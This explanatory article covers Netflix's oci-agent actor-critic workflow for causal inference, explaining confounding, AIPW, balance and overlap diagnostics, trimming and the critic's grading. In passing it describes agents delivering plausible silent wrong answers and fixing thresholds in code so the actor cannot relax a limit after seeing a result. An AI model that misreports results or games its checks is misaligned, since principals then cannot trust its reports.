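# Pairing an analyst agent with a critic agent in data analysis

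## The three roles and the problem they address

Actor-critic data analysis divides statistical work between two AI agents. The actor runs the analysis and a set of checks on it, and the critic reviews the actor's output for faults in the reasoning and conclusions. A human, the principal, sets the question and is responsible for the result. Netflix uses these three names in oci-agent, an open-source package released in June 2026 that estimates cause and effect from records of what people did, without an experiment.

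One question Netflix has put to it is whether trying one of the company's new offerings beyond streaming video, such as games, makes a subscriber more likely to stay. Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) call the new offering Type X in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*. They first gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model, a written analysis plan and no other support. The model chose a linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation between using Type X and staying while adjusting for other recorded traits, such as earlier viewing. The choice was defensible and the report looked finished, but the same model working inside oci-agent estimated an effect a quarter as large.

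Netflix's team traces the gap to early adopters, who tend to be heavier users of the service or devoted fans of the titles behind the new offering. Many of them would have stayed anyway. In an invented example, 90% of the members who tried Type X still subscribe two months later, against 80% of those who didn't. If 88% of the triers would have stayed regardless, Type X accounts for two of the ten points, and a report that credits it with all ten overstates its effect by a factor of five.

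The treatment is the thing whose effect the analyst wants to estimate, here using Type X during a set period. The outcome is what the treatment might change, here whether the member still subscribes two months later. A confounder is a trait that influences both, such as general keenness on Netflix, and so makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment had no effect.

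Confidence intervals and p-values, as analysts usually report them, account for chance variation but not for bias in the comparison. With millions of members, chance variation is small, so a badly confounded estimate can have a narrow interval and a tiny p-value. To a reader who doesn't know about the early adopters, the estimate looks unusually solid.

### Why an analysis is harder to check than code

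A programmer who asks an agent for a sorting function can run it on a list and check that the list comes back sorted. Anthropic (2026), in a post on how its staff query company data through Claude, says that analytics is harder to check. Software has tests and documentation that help catch what a model makes up, but a business question often has one right answer from one right source, and no deterministic way to prove that the agent found it. To count active users, for example, an agent must decide what counts as active, whether to include fraudulent accounts and how far back to look. Every combination of those choices gives a query that runs and returns a number. Anthropic automates 95% of its business queries with Claude, at about 95% accuracy. It worries most about silent errors, which are wrong results that look plausible enough for people to use without objecting, and says it has no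 robust solution for them yet.

Silent errors can be very ordinary. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples from office work, including a compliance report that counts every transaction instead of only those in the relevant jurisdiction, and a written explanation that says trial accounts were left out when the query had included them. Such errors also seem to be common. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited DS-STAR, a data-science agent that already verifies its own plans in rounds, on 1,054 benchmark tasks. It scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of those cases (69.8%) it delivered a normal-looking wrong answer, and it failed to deliver any answer on only 84 tasks. In one example, an agent that had to set two top-five rankings side by side instead paired every row of one with every row of the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. All these runs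 used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the exact rate may not carry over to others. More important for practice, Yan and colleagues could count the errors only because benchmarks come with answer keys, which an analyst with a new question doesn't have.

Data analysis differs from software only in degree here, because coding agents also fail silently. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports that when a model misread a programming task, its five wrong patches were nearly identical, so running it again reproduced the mistake. But those tasks had tests that could catch the wrong patches.

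A second analysis does not establish which answer is correct. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents with different personas and underlying models reached different yet defensible conclusions from identical data. An AI reviewer judged 86% of the reports methodologically sound, according to the summary in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), and the spread of effect sizes and conclusions was still comparable to what studies of many human analysts find. So two agents can disagree without either making a mistake that a reviewer could identify, and a critic that looks only for mistakes would pass both analyses.

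Causal questions have a further difficulty, which no amount of extra data removes. Each member either tried Type X or didn't, and nobody observes what the same member would have done in the other case. Write Y(1) for a member's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The raw gap between triers and non-triers then splits into two parts:

observed gap = [average Y(1) − average Y(0), among triers] + [average Y(0) among triers − average Y(0) among non-triers]

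The first bracket is the effect on those who tried Type X, and the second is the difference that already existed between triers and non-triers. In the invented example above, they are 2 and 8 points. Both include the average Y(0) among triers (88% in the example), which is not in any database. The analyst has to infer it from non-triers who resemble the triers, so the inference is less reliable when the resemblance is weaker.

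An experiment would avoid this by assigning the treatment at random, which makes the second bracket zero on average, but Netflix cannot randomise whether a member actually plays a game. Chou and colleagues did test oci-agent against known answers, mostly using synthetic datasets in which whoever generated the data also set the effect. They had no known answer for the Type X question, so they treat the larger estimate as the bad one because of a fault in the comparison behind it. When ground truth is missing, they generally audit the process instead, largely by dividing the work into roles.

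### Who does what

The principal is a human user, such as a data scientist, who remains accountable for a thorough and correct analysis. The principal writes the analysis plan, which states the question, treatment, outcome and likely confounders, and judges the results at the end.

The actor turns the plan into a specification, the written list of choices (data, variables, method, settings) that fixes one run of the analysis. Writing these choices down is useful because most disagreement seems to start with them. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 Claude Code agents testing six hypotheses about trading in a large stock-market fund. Their estimates differed mainly because of a few choices of method, and agents that made the same choice differed little in how they carried it out. A reviewer with limited time would therefore probably learn more from the specification than from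 the code.

The actor also computes diagnostics, which check whether the analysis meets the conditions its conclusion needs, such as whether triers and non-triers looked alike before Type X came along. Diagnostics are the closest thing here to software tests, but they are weaker. A failed diagnostic is good evidence of a problem, but diagnostics can only check what someone recorded. If keen fans differ from other members in a way that no column captures, triers and non-triers can match on every column and the estimate can still be wrong.

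The critic reads the actor's output and gives a verdict on its claims. A claim is a single statement in the report that the data are supposed to support, and the same number can be used to support several claims. For example, "Members who used Type X stayed longer" describes the records, while "Type X makes members stay longer" is a causal claim and needs much more evidence. A critic can accept the first and reject the second without disputing the arithmetic.

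An artifact is any saved product of this work that others can open or rerun. The table traces the main artifacts through Netflix's workflow, as Chou and colleagues and InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* describe it. A notebook is a file that contains code, its output and commentary.

| Artifact | Who produces it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis plan | Principal | Actor |
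| Specification | Actor | Critic and principal |
| Executed notebook, with the estimate and diagnostics | Actor | Critic and principal |
| Critic's report, with a rating, caveats and proposed changes to the specification | Critic | Actor and principal |

At Netflix, the critic interprets and summarizes the results as well as finding fault with them. Some of the claims that reach the principal are therefore in the critic's own words, and the principal has to challenge them because no other agent does.

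Actor and critic are roles, and their definitions don't require different models. In the Type X case, Netflix ran its workflow on Sonnet 4.6, the same model that had produced the unaided report.

### Where the name comes from

"Actor-critic" is an older term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. There the actor is a rule for choosing actions, with adjustable parameters θ, and the critic is a second function, V, that predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. After each action the critic's prediction meets what actually happened. In the simplest version the discrepancy is

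δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, s and s′ are the situations before and after the action, and γ discounts later rewards. A positive δ means that things went better than the critic expected. The training procedure then shifts θ so that the actor takes that action more often, and it corrects V as well. Both parts are permanently different afterwards.

In data analysis with language models, criticism changes the current work, not the model. The critic that Google added to Jules, its coding agent, in August 2025 works the same way. It reviews a proposed code change in a single pass, flags problems without fixing them, and returns the change for another try until it has nothing left to flag. Google says the pattern draws on reinforcement learning, except that the feedback influences the current state and next steps "instead of updating learning parameters".

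The analogy is inexact because the actor here doesn't learn from being criticised. If it overlooks early adopters in one session and the critic objects, it is just as likely to overlook them in the next, unless somebody writes the lesson into its standing instructions. Netflix keeps playbooks for such cases, and Anthropic has a scheduled agent that collects users' corrections and drafts fixes to the reference documents its agents read.

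The other difference seems more serious. In reinforcement learning, the reward r comes from outside and corrects a mistaken critic. A critic of data analysis gets no such correction during the work. Google describes the Jules critic as close to a "reference-free" method, meaning that it judges correctness without a reference answer. Its objections may be good or bad, and nothing in the loop distinguishes them.

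### Similar splits under other names

Several research systems also divide the work between two agents but use other labels, which don't reliably indicate what the second agent does. *LAMBDA* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2025) pairs a programmer with an inspector. When the code throws an error, the inspector suggests a repair, and the two repeat this until the code runs or they reach a set number of attempts. The regression in the Type X case ran without errors, so this inspector would not have reviewed it. *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word inspector, but its inspector rebuilds the analysis from the analyst's written workflow to check whether the result is the same. This exposes steps missing from the write-up, but an unfair comparison would still pass if the analyst described it completely.

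*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI system of the same name that looks for patterns in AI agents' logs and separates discovery from validation. Agents called Scouts each read a sample of logs and propose hypotheses. Agents called Investigators each take one hypothesis, test it against the whole collection and label it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. An Investigator therefore bases its verdict on a new computation, whereas Netflix's critic works mainly from diagnostics that the actor has already run.

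Manglik and colleagues give a typical example of the system's output, a finding about agents that used Python code to answer expert-level exam questions. In 94 of 112 wrong answers, the code ran cleanly but implemented the wrong mathematical model. Nineteen of the logs included some cross-checking, but none of the checks caught the error because they only tested consistency within the wrong model. A critic that only re-verifies the actor's arithmetic would miss this kind of error too.

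People divided analytical work this way long before agents existed. In clinical trials, a second statistician often writes an independent program for the same analysis and compares the output. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) reports that 24 of the 31 British trials units answering a 2017 survey did this, mostly for the primary outcome. Double programming is good at catching coding slips but less reliable at catching a flaw in a plan that both programmers follow. A closer match to the critic's job is the "effective challenge" of statistical models that US regulators have asked of banks since 2011. The current text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, describes the challengers as people with expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation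 to bring about a change. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. A critic agent has no such standing in the organisation. It can refuse a good rating, but the principal decides whether the number goes to management anyway.

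## What the actor does: plan, specification, estimate and diagnostics

The actor starts from the principal's analysis plan. For the Type X question, the plan listed prior use of Type X and prior use of streaming video among the likely confounders. The actor turns the plan into a specification, enters the settings in a ready-made notebook, runs the notebook and uploads the executed copy to a file store. People at Netflix chose and coded the statistical method beforehand, so the actor is most likely to make mistakes when it translates the plan into settings.

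### The experiment behind the question

Netflix's tools follow target trial emulation, in which the analyst describes the randomised experiment that would answer the question and then imitates it as closely as existing records allow. Even when the experiment would be slow, expensive or impossible to run, describing it makes the analyst specify who would take part, what they would do and when follow-up would start. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) lists seven parts of the protocol for such an experiment. The table shows the paper's example, on hormone therapy and breast cancer, beside an invented protocol for Type X.

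| Part of the protocol | Hormone therapy | Type X (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women within five years of menopause, with no history of cancer and no recent hormone therapy | Members who subscribe on 1 March |
| Treatment strategies | Start the therapy, or refrain from it | Use Type X during March, or don't |
| Assignment | Random | Random in the imagined test; adjustment for confounders in the records |
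| Follow-up | Up to five years from assignment | 1 March to 31 May |
| Outcome | Breast cancer diagnosis | Still subscribing on 31 May |
| Causal contrast | Effect of assignment, and effect of following the strategy | Effect of actually using Type X |
| Analysis plan | Compare five-year risks, with adjustment | Compare retention, adjusting for traits recorded before March |

The dates in the right-hand column can bias the comparison between members who tried Type X and those who didn't. A member who cancels on 3 March has had two days to try Type X and will probably count as a non-trier who left. A member who first tries it on 28 March must have stayed until then. The non-triers therefore include most of the members who cancel early, and Type X appears to keep people subscribed even if it does nothing. The analyst could compare only members who still subscribe when March ends. That removes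 this bias but ignores any cancellations that Type X caused or prevented during March, and the code runs without an error in both versions.

Human researchers often make mistakes of this kind. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, 70% of which had at least one bias that came from the design rather than the data.

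There is some evidence on how well emulation works, mostly from medicine. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) matched 106 emulations with the trials they imitated. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation followed the trial's design closely. Nearly all the pairs concerned drugs, and the review left out behavioural interventions, which are closer to playing a game. Hernán and Robins also warn that confounding may be especially serious when a treatment is compared with no treatment instead of another active treatment. The Type X comparison is of the no-treatment kind.

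### The specification and the notebook

A plan in ordinary language leaves choices open that must be settled in the specification. According to InfoQ, the treatment in the Type X plan was the number of days on which a member engaged with the new type. A method for yes-or-no treatments needs a cut-off, which could be one day or five. The actor must also use confounders measured before the window. In the invented protocol above, hours watched in April would be a bad choice because Type X may have changed them, and adjusting for them could remove part of the effect.

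A real Netflix specification can be long. *Estimating Representative Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (Lal and Chou, 2025) describes the method behind the company's platform and applies it to a product feature called Feature A. The analysis adjusted for how often each user had used the feature and visited Netflix in the previous 7, 14 and 28 days, and for 25 more covariates (recorded traits used in the adjustment).

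These settings go into a template notebook. The language model supplies the inputs, and the notebook does its calculations with established open-source libraries such as EconML and DoubleML. Chou and colleagues use a template so that the agent doesn't have to rewrite known techniques, the principal has less code to read, and anyone can rerun the notebook to see where a number came from.

The template predates the agent. The slides *Learnings from scaling Causal ML at Netflix* (Alexandre, 2024) show a notebook for human analysts, configured through a settings file, with "opinionated" default models. It printed the robustness checks above the results so that analysts saw any problems before the answer.

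A default method matters because two respectable methods can give very different answers. Lal and Chou used two methods to estimate the effect of using Feature A on later visits, with the same data on about 4.3 million users. The first method predicts both the treatment and the outcome from the covariates, then regresses what is left of the outcome on what is left of the treatment. It gave an effect of 0.021 standard deviations of visits per standard deviation of use. Netflix's default method gave 0.788, nearly 40 times as much. The confidence intervals were narrow and far apart.

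The two methods average over users differently. Visits rose steeply between no use and a little use of Feature A, then fell slightly with further use. The default method weights each part of this curve by the number of users there, and since most users never touched the feature, its estimate mostly reflects the steep rise. The regression gives most weight to users whose behaviour is hard to predict. These tend to be heavy users, so its estimate mostly reflects the slight decline. An agent free to choose its method might have reported either a large effect or a negligible one.

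Netflix has since extended oci-agent to handle several treatments at once. For these it uses a partially linear model, the same family as the regression in Lal and Chou's example, so despite the default, whoever writes the specification still has to ask whether the effect is roughly the same size for everyone and at every dose.

### The estimate

For a single yes-or-no treatment, the notebook uses augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). The method needs three predictions for every member:

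- e(x), the propensity score, is the probability that a member with traits x takes the treatment.
- μ₁(x) is the average outcome among treated members with traits x.
- μ₀(x) is the average outcome among untreated members with traits x.

Machine-learning models estimate all three, and a hat (ê, μ̂₁, μ̂₀) marks an estimate. For member i, let Xᵢ be the recorded traits, Tᵢ the treatment (1 for members who tried Type X, 0 for the others) and Yᵢ the outcome (1 for members who stayed, 0 for those who left). The AIPW score of that member is

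φ̂ᵢ = μ̂₁(Xᵢ) − μ̂₀(Xᵢ) + Tᵢ(Yᵢ − μ̂₁(Xᵢ)) / ê(Xᵢ) − (1 − Tᵢ)(Yᵢ − μ̂₀(Xᵢ)) / (1 − ê(Xᵢ))

and the estimated effect is the average score over all n members, τ̂ = (1/n) Σ φ̂ᵢ.

The first two terms are the effect that the outcome models predict. The other two correct that prediction with what actually happened, and only one of them applies to any given member. Suppose a member tried Type X and stayed, and the models predicted a 0.8 chance of staying with Type X and 0.7 without it. At a propensity of 0.5 the score is

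0.8 − 0.7 + (1 − 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.5

Dividing by the propensity lets each treated member stand in for similar untreated members. At a propensity of 0.5 there is about one similar untreated member for each treated member, and at 0.01 there are 99.

The models that predict each member's values are fitted without that member's data, which is called cross-fitting. Otherwise a flexible model could partly memorise the outcomes it is supposed to predict, and the correction terms would be too small. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) combines cross-fitting with scores that are barely affected by small errors in the models, so that ordinary confidence intervals remain valid. This family of methods is usually called double machine learning.

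AIPW is "doubly robust", which means that the estimate approaches the true effect in large samples if either the propensity model or the outcome models do. Some algebra shows why. Among members with the same traits, the treated half of the score has an average error of

(μ̂₁ − μ₁) × (1 − e/ê)

This error is a product, so it is zero when either factor is zero. When both models are slightly wrong, each model's error reduces the effect of the other's. For example, if the outcome model predicts 0.9 where the truth is 0.8, and the propensity model gives 0.55 where the truth is 0.5, the remaining error is about 0.009. The same argument holds for the untreated half.

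The guarantee requires unconfoundedness, which means that among members with the same recorded traits, whether someone took the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. If early adopters were keener in ways the recorded traits don't capture, this condition would fail, however well both models fit the data.

### What a small propensity does to the estimate

Now give the same member a propensity of 0.01. The score becomes

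0.8 − 0.7 + (1 − 0.8) / 0.01 = 20.1

No member's chance of staying can rise by 20.1, which is 2,010 percentage points. If the member had left instead, the score would have been −79.9. With a 0.8 chance of staying, the mean of these two scores is 0.1, the predicted effect. But the average needs many such members who try to be reliable, and at a propensity of 0.01 they are rare. In a sample of 1,000 members, this one person's decision to stay or leave moves the estimate by 10 percentage points, as much as the predicted effect. For members with these outcome probabilities, the variance of the scores is about 22 times as high at a propensity of 0.01 as at 0.5, so an analyst would need about 22 times as many of them for the same precision.

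Double robustness also helps less here. Suppose the propensity model overestimates the propensity by 0.01. If the true propensity is 0.5, about 2% of any error in the outcome model remains uncorrected, but if the true propensity is 0.01, half of the error remains.

Overlap requires comparable treated and untreated members, so few members should have a propensity (probability of treatment) close to 0 or 1. In the Type X data, the vast majority had a tiny estimated probability of using the new offering. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) tests estimators in a related setting and finds that, without some remedy, limited overlap also makes the doubly robust estimator substantially imprecise.

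### Three populations, three effects

The notebook reports up to three estimands, each averaging the treatment effect over a different group of members. The average treatment effect (ATE) is E[Y(1) − Y(0)] over all members, where E denotes an average. The average effect on the treated (ATT) is the same average over members who took the treatment. The average effect in the overlap population (ATO) covers only members whose propensity lies within set bounds, which are 0.1 and 0.9 in Netflix's playbook.

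These can differ a lot. The next table shows 1,000 invented members in three groups, with the true effect of Type X on retention in each.

| Group | Members | Propensity | Triers | Effect on retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual viewers | 900 | 0.01 | 9 | 1 point |
| Regular viewers | 80 | 0.50 | 40 | 5 points |
| Devoted fans | 20 | 0.95 | 19 | 2 points |

The ATE is 1.3 points, because casual viewers dominate the membership. The ATT is 3.6 points, because most triers are regular viewers. The ATO is 5 points and describes 8% of the members. Each is the correct answer to a different question. A manager who wants to promote Type X to everyone needs the ATE, but it is the estimate the data support least, because all the evidence on what Type X does for 900 people comes from nine.

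We can sometimes estimate the ATT even when we can't estimate the ATE. The ATT only requires an estimate of what the triers would have done without Type X, and when few people try something, there are usually plenty of non-triers to compare them with. High propensities are the problem for the ATT. In the table, only one devoted fan didn't try Type X, and that person has to represent the 19 who did.

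Other authors use the term ATO differently. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) describes overlap weights, which keep every member but weight each by e(1 − e), so members with e near 0.5 count most. On the invented data, these weights give an effect of 3.7 points instead of 5. A report of an "overlap" effect should therefore include the definition used.

### Diagnostics and their thresholds

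**Covariate balance.** The notebook compares the two groups on each trait as it stood before the treatment. The measure is the standardized mean difference,

d = (mean among treated − mean among untreated) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations in the two groups. If triers watched 30 hours in the month before and non-triers 20, with a standard deviation of 12 in both groups, d is 10/12, or 0.83. Netflix's limit is 0.2, so this fails badly.

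A significance test would be a poor substitute for the standardized difference, d, because its result depends on sample size in a way that d does not. With a million members in each group, a gap of 0.1 hours would be highly significant, although d would be only 0.008.

Failing the balance check before weighting is normal. The useful check comes after weighting, when a trier with a propensity of 0.25 counts as four members and a non-trier with the same propensity counts as one and a third. Weighting worked well in *Moving towards best practice when using inverse probability of treatment weighting (IPTW)* (Austin and Stuart, 2015), which compared heart attack patients who did and didn't receive a beta-blocker on leaving hospital. Before weighting, 18 of 24 traits differed by more than 0.1, and afterwards the largest difference was 0.021. If large gaps persist after weighting, the propensity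 model probably needs work, or the groups are too different to compare.

The limit is a convention. Austin and Stuart report no consensus on a threshold, but some researchers use 0.1. Netflix accepts differences up to 0.2, and *Framework for identifying drug repurposing candidates from observational healthcare data* does the same. If weighting brought the triers and non-triers above to averages of 24 and 22.5 hours, d would be 0.125, which passes under Netflix's limit but fails under the 0.1 limit. Groups with equal averages can still differ in spread or in combinations of traits, and Austin and Stuart recommend checking those as well.

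The second check, **overlap**, tests whether the estimated propensities stay between 0.1 and 0.9. If they don't, under the playbook the agent should trim the sample by dropping the members outside that range, then estimate the effect among the rest. In *Teaching hospitals and their influence on survival after valve replacement procedures*, one patient's treatment was so improbable that their weight was about 505. Restricting propensities to 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the largest weight to about 10 and the largest standardized difference from 0.27 to 0.076.

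Trimming also changes the population the estimate refers to, as *Nonparametric tests for treatment effect heterogeneity in observational studies* (2021) points out. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that trimming makes the procedure more arbitrary, since some statisticians cut at 0.1 and 0.9 and others at 0.05 and 0.95. In the Type X case, the smaller estimate seems to come from trimmed data, while the baseline regression used everyone, so part of the fourfold gap between them may reflect the change of population rather than a correction of bias. The workflow requires the critic to state this change in its report.

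A **placebo outcome** is one that the treatment can't have affected. Hernán and Robins suggest brain cancer or pneumonia for the study of hormone therapy. For Type X, an analyst could use something members did before the window opened, such as their viewing in February. If the same method finds that using Type X in March "raised" viewing in February, the two groups must have differed in some way that the adjustment missed. InfoQ reports that the Type X analysis failed a placebo test.

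There is no fixed threshold for passing this test, but an estimated effect clearly different from zero is a warning. The placebo outcome must not be one of the traits the method already adjusts for, or it will pass automatically. It should also share its confounders with the real outcome. For example, devotion to a particular game might not affect a fan's viewing in February but strongly affect whether the fan cancels in May. The placebo test would miss that confounder, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

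**Sensitivity analysis.** The last check repeats the estimate under other reasonable choices. Netflix varied the trimming range for Type X and found the estimate quite stable once it had dropped members with propensities outside 0.005 to 0.995, so the result didn't depend on the choice of 0.1. If the estimate had changed sharply with each new cut-off, the principal would have had good reason not to report a single figure.

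A different kind of sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result away. If an unrecorded trait raised retention by 10 percentage points and were 20 points more common among triers than among otherwise similar non-triers, it would add 2 points to the estimate. Whether such a trait is plausible depends on facts about Netflix's members that rerunning the notebook can't reveal.

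### Why fixed code computes the checks

The template runs the same diagnostics every time, including those that count against the estimate, so the actor doesn't choose which to run. Human analysts often leave diagnostics out. Austin and Stuart examined 29 medical studies from 2014 that used propensity weighting, and only 14 had compared the groups' traits after weighting. The thresholds are also fixed, so the actor can't relax a limit to keep a result it has already seen.

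The critic interprets the results once they have been calculated. A standardized difference of 0.15 in hours watched probably matters more than the same difference in screen size, because hours watched is more likely to predict who stays, but a table of differences doesn't contain that information. A threshold also can't determine whether to narrow a claim about "members" to those who were neither very likely nor very unlikely to try Type X. A language model can reason about both questions, and if it reasons badly, the principal can still read the computed numbers.

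Airbnb has taken a similar approach to data from randomised experiments. In *Closing the Loop*, Wong and Creux (2026) give an agent one software framework in which it must state how the experiment assigned people before it can fit a model. An agent using the framework produced more correct code in fewer lines than one that wrote its own analysis.

### How much the tools contribute

Chou and colleagues tested the notebook's statistics on 231 synthetic datasets from a 2016 competition at the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC), for which the true effects were known. The notebook's estimates of the effect on the treated were competitive with those of the 44 methods in the competition, many of which experts had tuned by hand, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time.

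To find out what the tools add to a language model, they then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same kind of plan with five levels of support:

1. The model received the plan, a small sample of the data and the location of the full file.
2. It received the full dataset inside the prompt.
3. It could write and run Python code, with a method of its own choice.
4. It could do the same, with an instruction to use double machine learning.
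5. It used the full oci-agent notebook workflow.

The test covered ten randomly chosen ACIC datasets. At the first level, the model made up answers that were uncorrelated with the truth. At the fifth level, it recovered the true effect in nine of the ten datasets.

The full workflow also had the lowest error of the five and the best interval score. This score is the width of a confidence interval plus a penalty if the interval misses the true value, so an interval can't score well just by being very narrow or very wide. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance of the miss. An interval from 1 to 3 scores 2 if the true value is 2.5, and 22 if it is 3.5.

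The comparison with the fourth level is the most informative, because at that level the model could run code and knew which family of methods to use. It still had many choices to make, and Lal and Chou's example suggests how much they can matter. However, the comparison covers only ten datasets and one model. A stronger model might write better code on its own and need the template less for accuracy, though the template could still make its work easier to check.

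### A test on real earnings data

Synthetic data may be tidier than real records, so Chou and colleagues also used a study of job training that Robert LaLonde published in 1986. In a randomised experiment, the training had raised participants' 1978 earnings by an estimated 1,794 dollars. Later researchers replaced the experiment's control group with people from two US surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). The task is to recover the experimental estimate from these mismatched groups. Comparing the groups' average earnings suggests that training lowered participants' earnings by 15,205 dollars a year with the PSID group and 8,498 with the CPS group.

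The figure of 1,794 dollars appears throughout the literature, so a model might have memorized it in training. The team therefore disguised the data by drawing new samples from the original records, renaming the columns and shifting the treated people's earnings. The shifts moved the true effect by up to twice its size in either direction. A model repeating the memorized figure would have stayed near 1,794 whatever the shift. When Sonnet 4.6 had the full data in its prompt, its estimates instead rose by about 80 cents for every dollar added to the true effect and almost never fell very close to 1,794, so memorization doesn't explain them.

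The team then ran all five levels on 20 disguised samples for each survey. The full workflow had a median error of 52% with the PSID group and 19% with the CPS group, or about $930 and $340 on a target of $1,794. These errors are far smaller than those from subtracting averages, but an agency deciding whether training was worth its cost could hardly rely on the PSID figure. The critic refused to certify nearly all of the PSID runs.

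The lower levels did much worse. Even when the model wrote its own code, with or without the instruction to use double machine learning, its error wasn't reliably below 100%, the error from always answering zero. The instruction named only an estimator, so the result fits a finding in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator in samples with overlap as poor as LaLonde's.

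Both five-level comparisons measure what tools and templates add to a model. They don't isolate the critic's effect, because neither compares the notebook alone with the same notebook plus a critic's revisions.

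## How the critic turns diagnostics into a verdict on claims

The critic in oci-agent starts once the actor's notebook has run. It reads the output, including the estimates and diagnostics, and writes a report that summarizes the result, names gaps in the analysis and proposes changes to the specification. It also grades the analysis. InfoQ lists three grades, which the table illustrates with invented Type X results.

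| Grade | A result that might earn it |
|---|---|
| Not satisfactory | Most members had almost no chance of trying Type X, and the analysis still gives an effect for all members |
| Satisfactory with caveats | The checks pass after trimming, and the report limits the effect to the members who remain |
| Fully satisfactory | The checks pass for the whole membership, and the critic finds no gap that matters |

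Netflix also gives its agents playbooks, written instructions for common failures. After the agents trim a sample because of poor overlap, the critic must flag that the trustworthy figure is now the average treatment effect in the overlap population (ATO). Since that caveat is required, a trimmed analysis presumably can't earn the top grade.

A single grade for a whole notebook is rather coarse, because the same notebook can report an effect on the treated that is well supported by the data and an effect on everyone that is barely supported. A principal who reads only the grade won't know which effect it refers to.

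Some critics of data analysis don't work from diagnostics. *ANAGENT For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes interpretations of the tables and figures in scientific papers. Its critic assesses each draft on five dimensions of quality and returns feedback to the agent that wrote it. Such a critic can catch a sentence that misreads a table, but if the table compares two groups of people, it cannot determine whether those groups were comparable to begin with.

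### Checking a condition and challenging a claim

The critic has to read the diagnostics and then judge the claims, and doing one well doesn't guarantee doing the other well. Reading a diagnostic means checking whether a stated condition holds. For example, if the standardized difference in hours watched is 0.15 and the limit is 0.2, the condition holds, and one line of code can check this.

The critic challenges a claim by checking whether a sentence in the report follows from the evidence. Suppose every diagnostic passes and the notebook's estimate of the effect on the treated is 3.6 points. The report can then say "Type X made the members who tried it 3.6 points more likely to stay", provided no confounder is missing. The same diagnostics and estimate don't support "Promoting Type X to all members would raise retention by 3.6 points", because members who haven't tried it may respond differently.

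Some claims still hold when a diagnostic fails. For example, "90% of the members who tried Type X still subscribe" is true however poor the overlap, because it doesn't compare those members with anyone else.

### Kinds of challenge

A critic can object to the data, the comparison, the method, the scope of the claim or the failure to consider a rival explanation. The examples below come from published analyses. In most of them, people found the problem without a critic agent.

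A claim may describe something other than what the analyst measured. In Netflix's study of Feature A, Lal and Chou divided the number of times each user used the feature by their number of visits. Someone who visited twice and used it both times therefore has a higher value than someone who used it 10 times in 20 visits. A critic should object to the sentence "people who use Feature A more often come back more", because the analysis measured use per visit. The sample also included only users with at least one visit during the 28 days, so the analysis would not support a claim about all subscribers.

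Comparing the groups' traits from before the treatment makes an unfair comparison easier to spot. In the LaLonde job-training data, the trainees earned an average of about $1,500 in 1975, before the programme, while the men in the PSID comparison group earned about $19,100. The figures in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* give a standardized difference of about 1.8, nine times Netflix's limit. The raw gap in 1978 earnings makes training look harmful, but it mostly reflects differences between the groups that existed before the programme.

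Sometimes the method is wrong, or the analyst has applied a good method wrongly. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 separate scripts for the 2016 ACIC competition, the source of Netflix's synthetic test data. Each script had to analyse all 7,700 datasets. Three didn't run, and eight did about as well as mid-ranked human entries. Others contained subtle conceptual mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the observations with the most estimation error. Two had average errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome.

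Any critic should reject an error of that size, but an evaluation of coverage alone, the share of intervals that contain the truth, would have passed the worst script. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the truth close to 95% of the time because they were on average 75 billion standard deviations wide.

A wrong method can also give a plausible number. The regression that showed almost no effect of Feature A would support the claim that the feature hardly matters, but Lal and Chou point out that this isn't true at any level of use in their data.

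Claims are often broader than the evidence supports. In another Netflix analysis, which Chou and colleagues describe without naming the treatment, the average effect on retention was positive. The principal suspected that the average hid differences between members and had oci-agent estimate a separate curve for each of four segments. Segment A benefited most, while Segment D gained almost nothing from higher doses. The claim "more use helps members stay" was therefore too broad. The principal raised the doubt here, and a critic working only from the average and its diagnostics might not have.

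Even when an estimate of an average effect is reliable, the estimates for subgroups may not be. With the CPS comparison group, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* obtained an average effect of job training close to the experimental one. But its estimates for trainees with particular traits ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 when the same method was applied to the experiment. A critic could reasonably accept a claim about the average effect and reject one about who benefits most.

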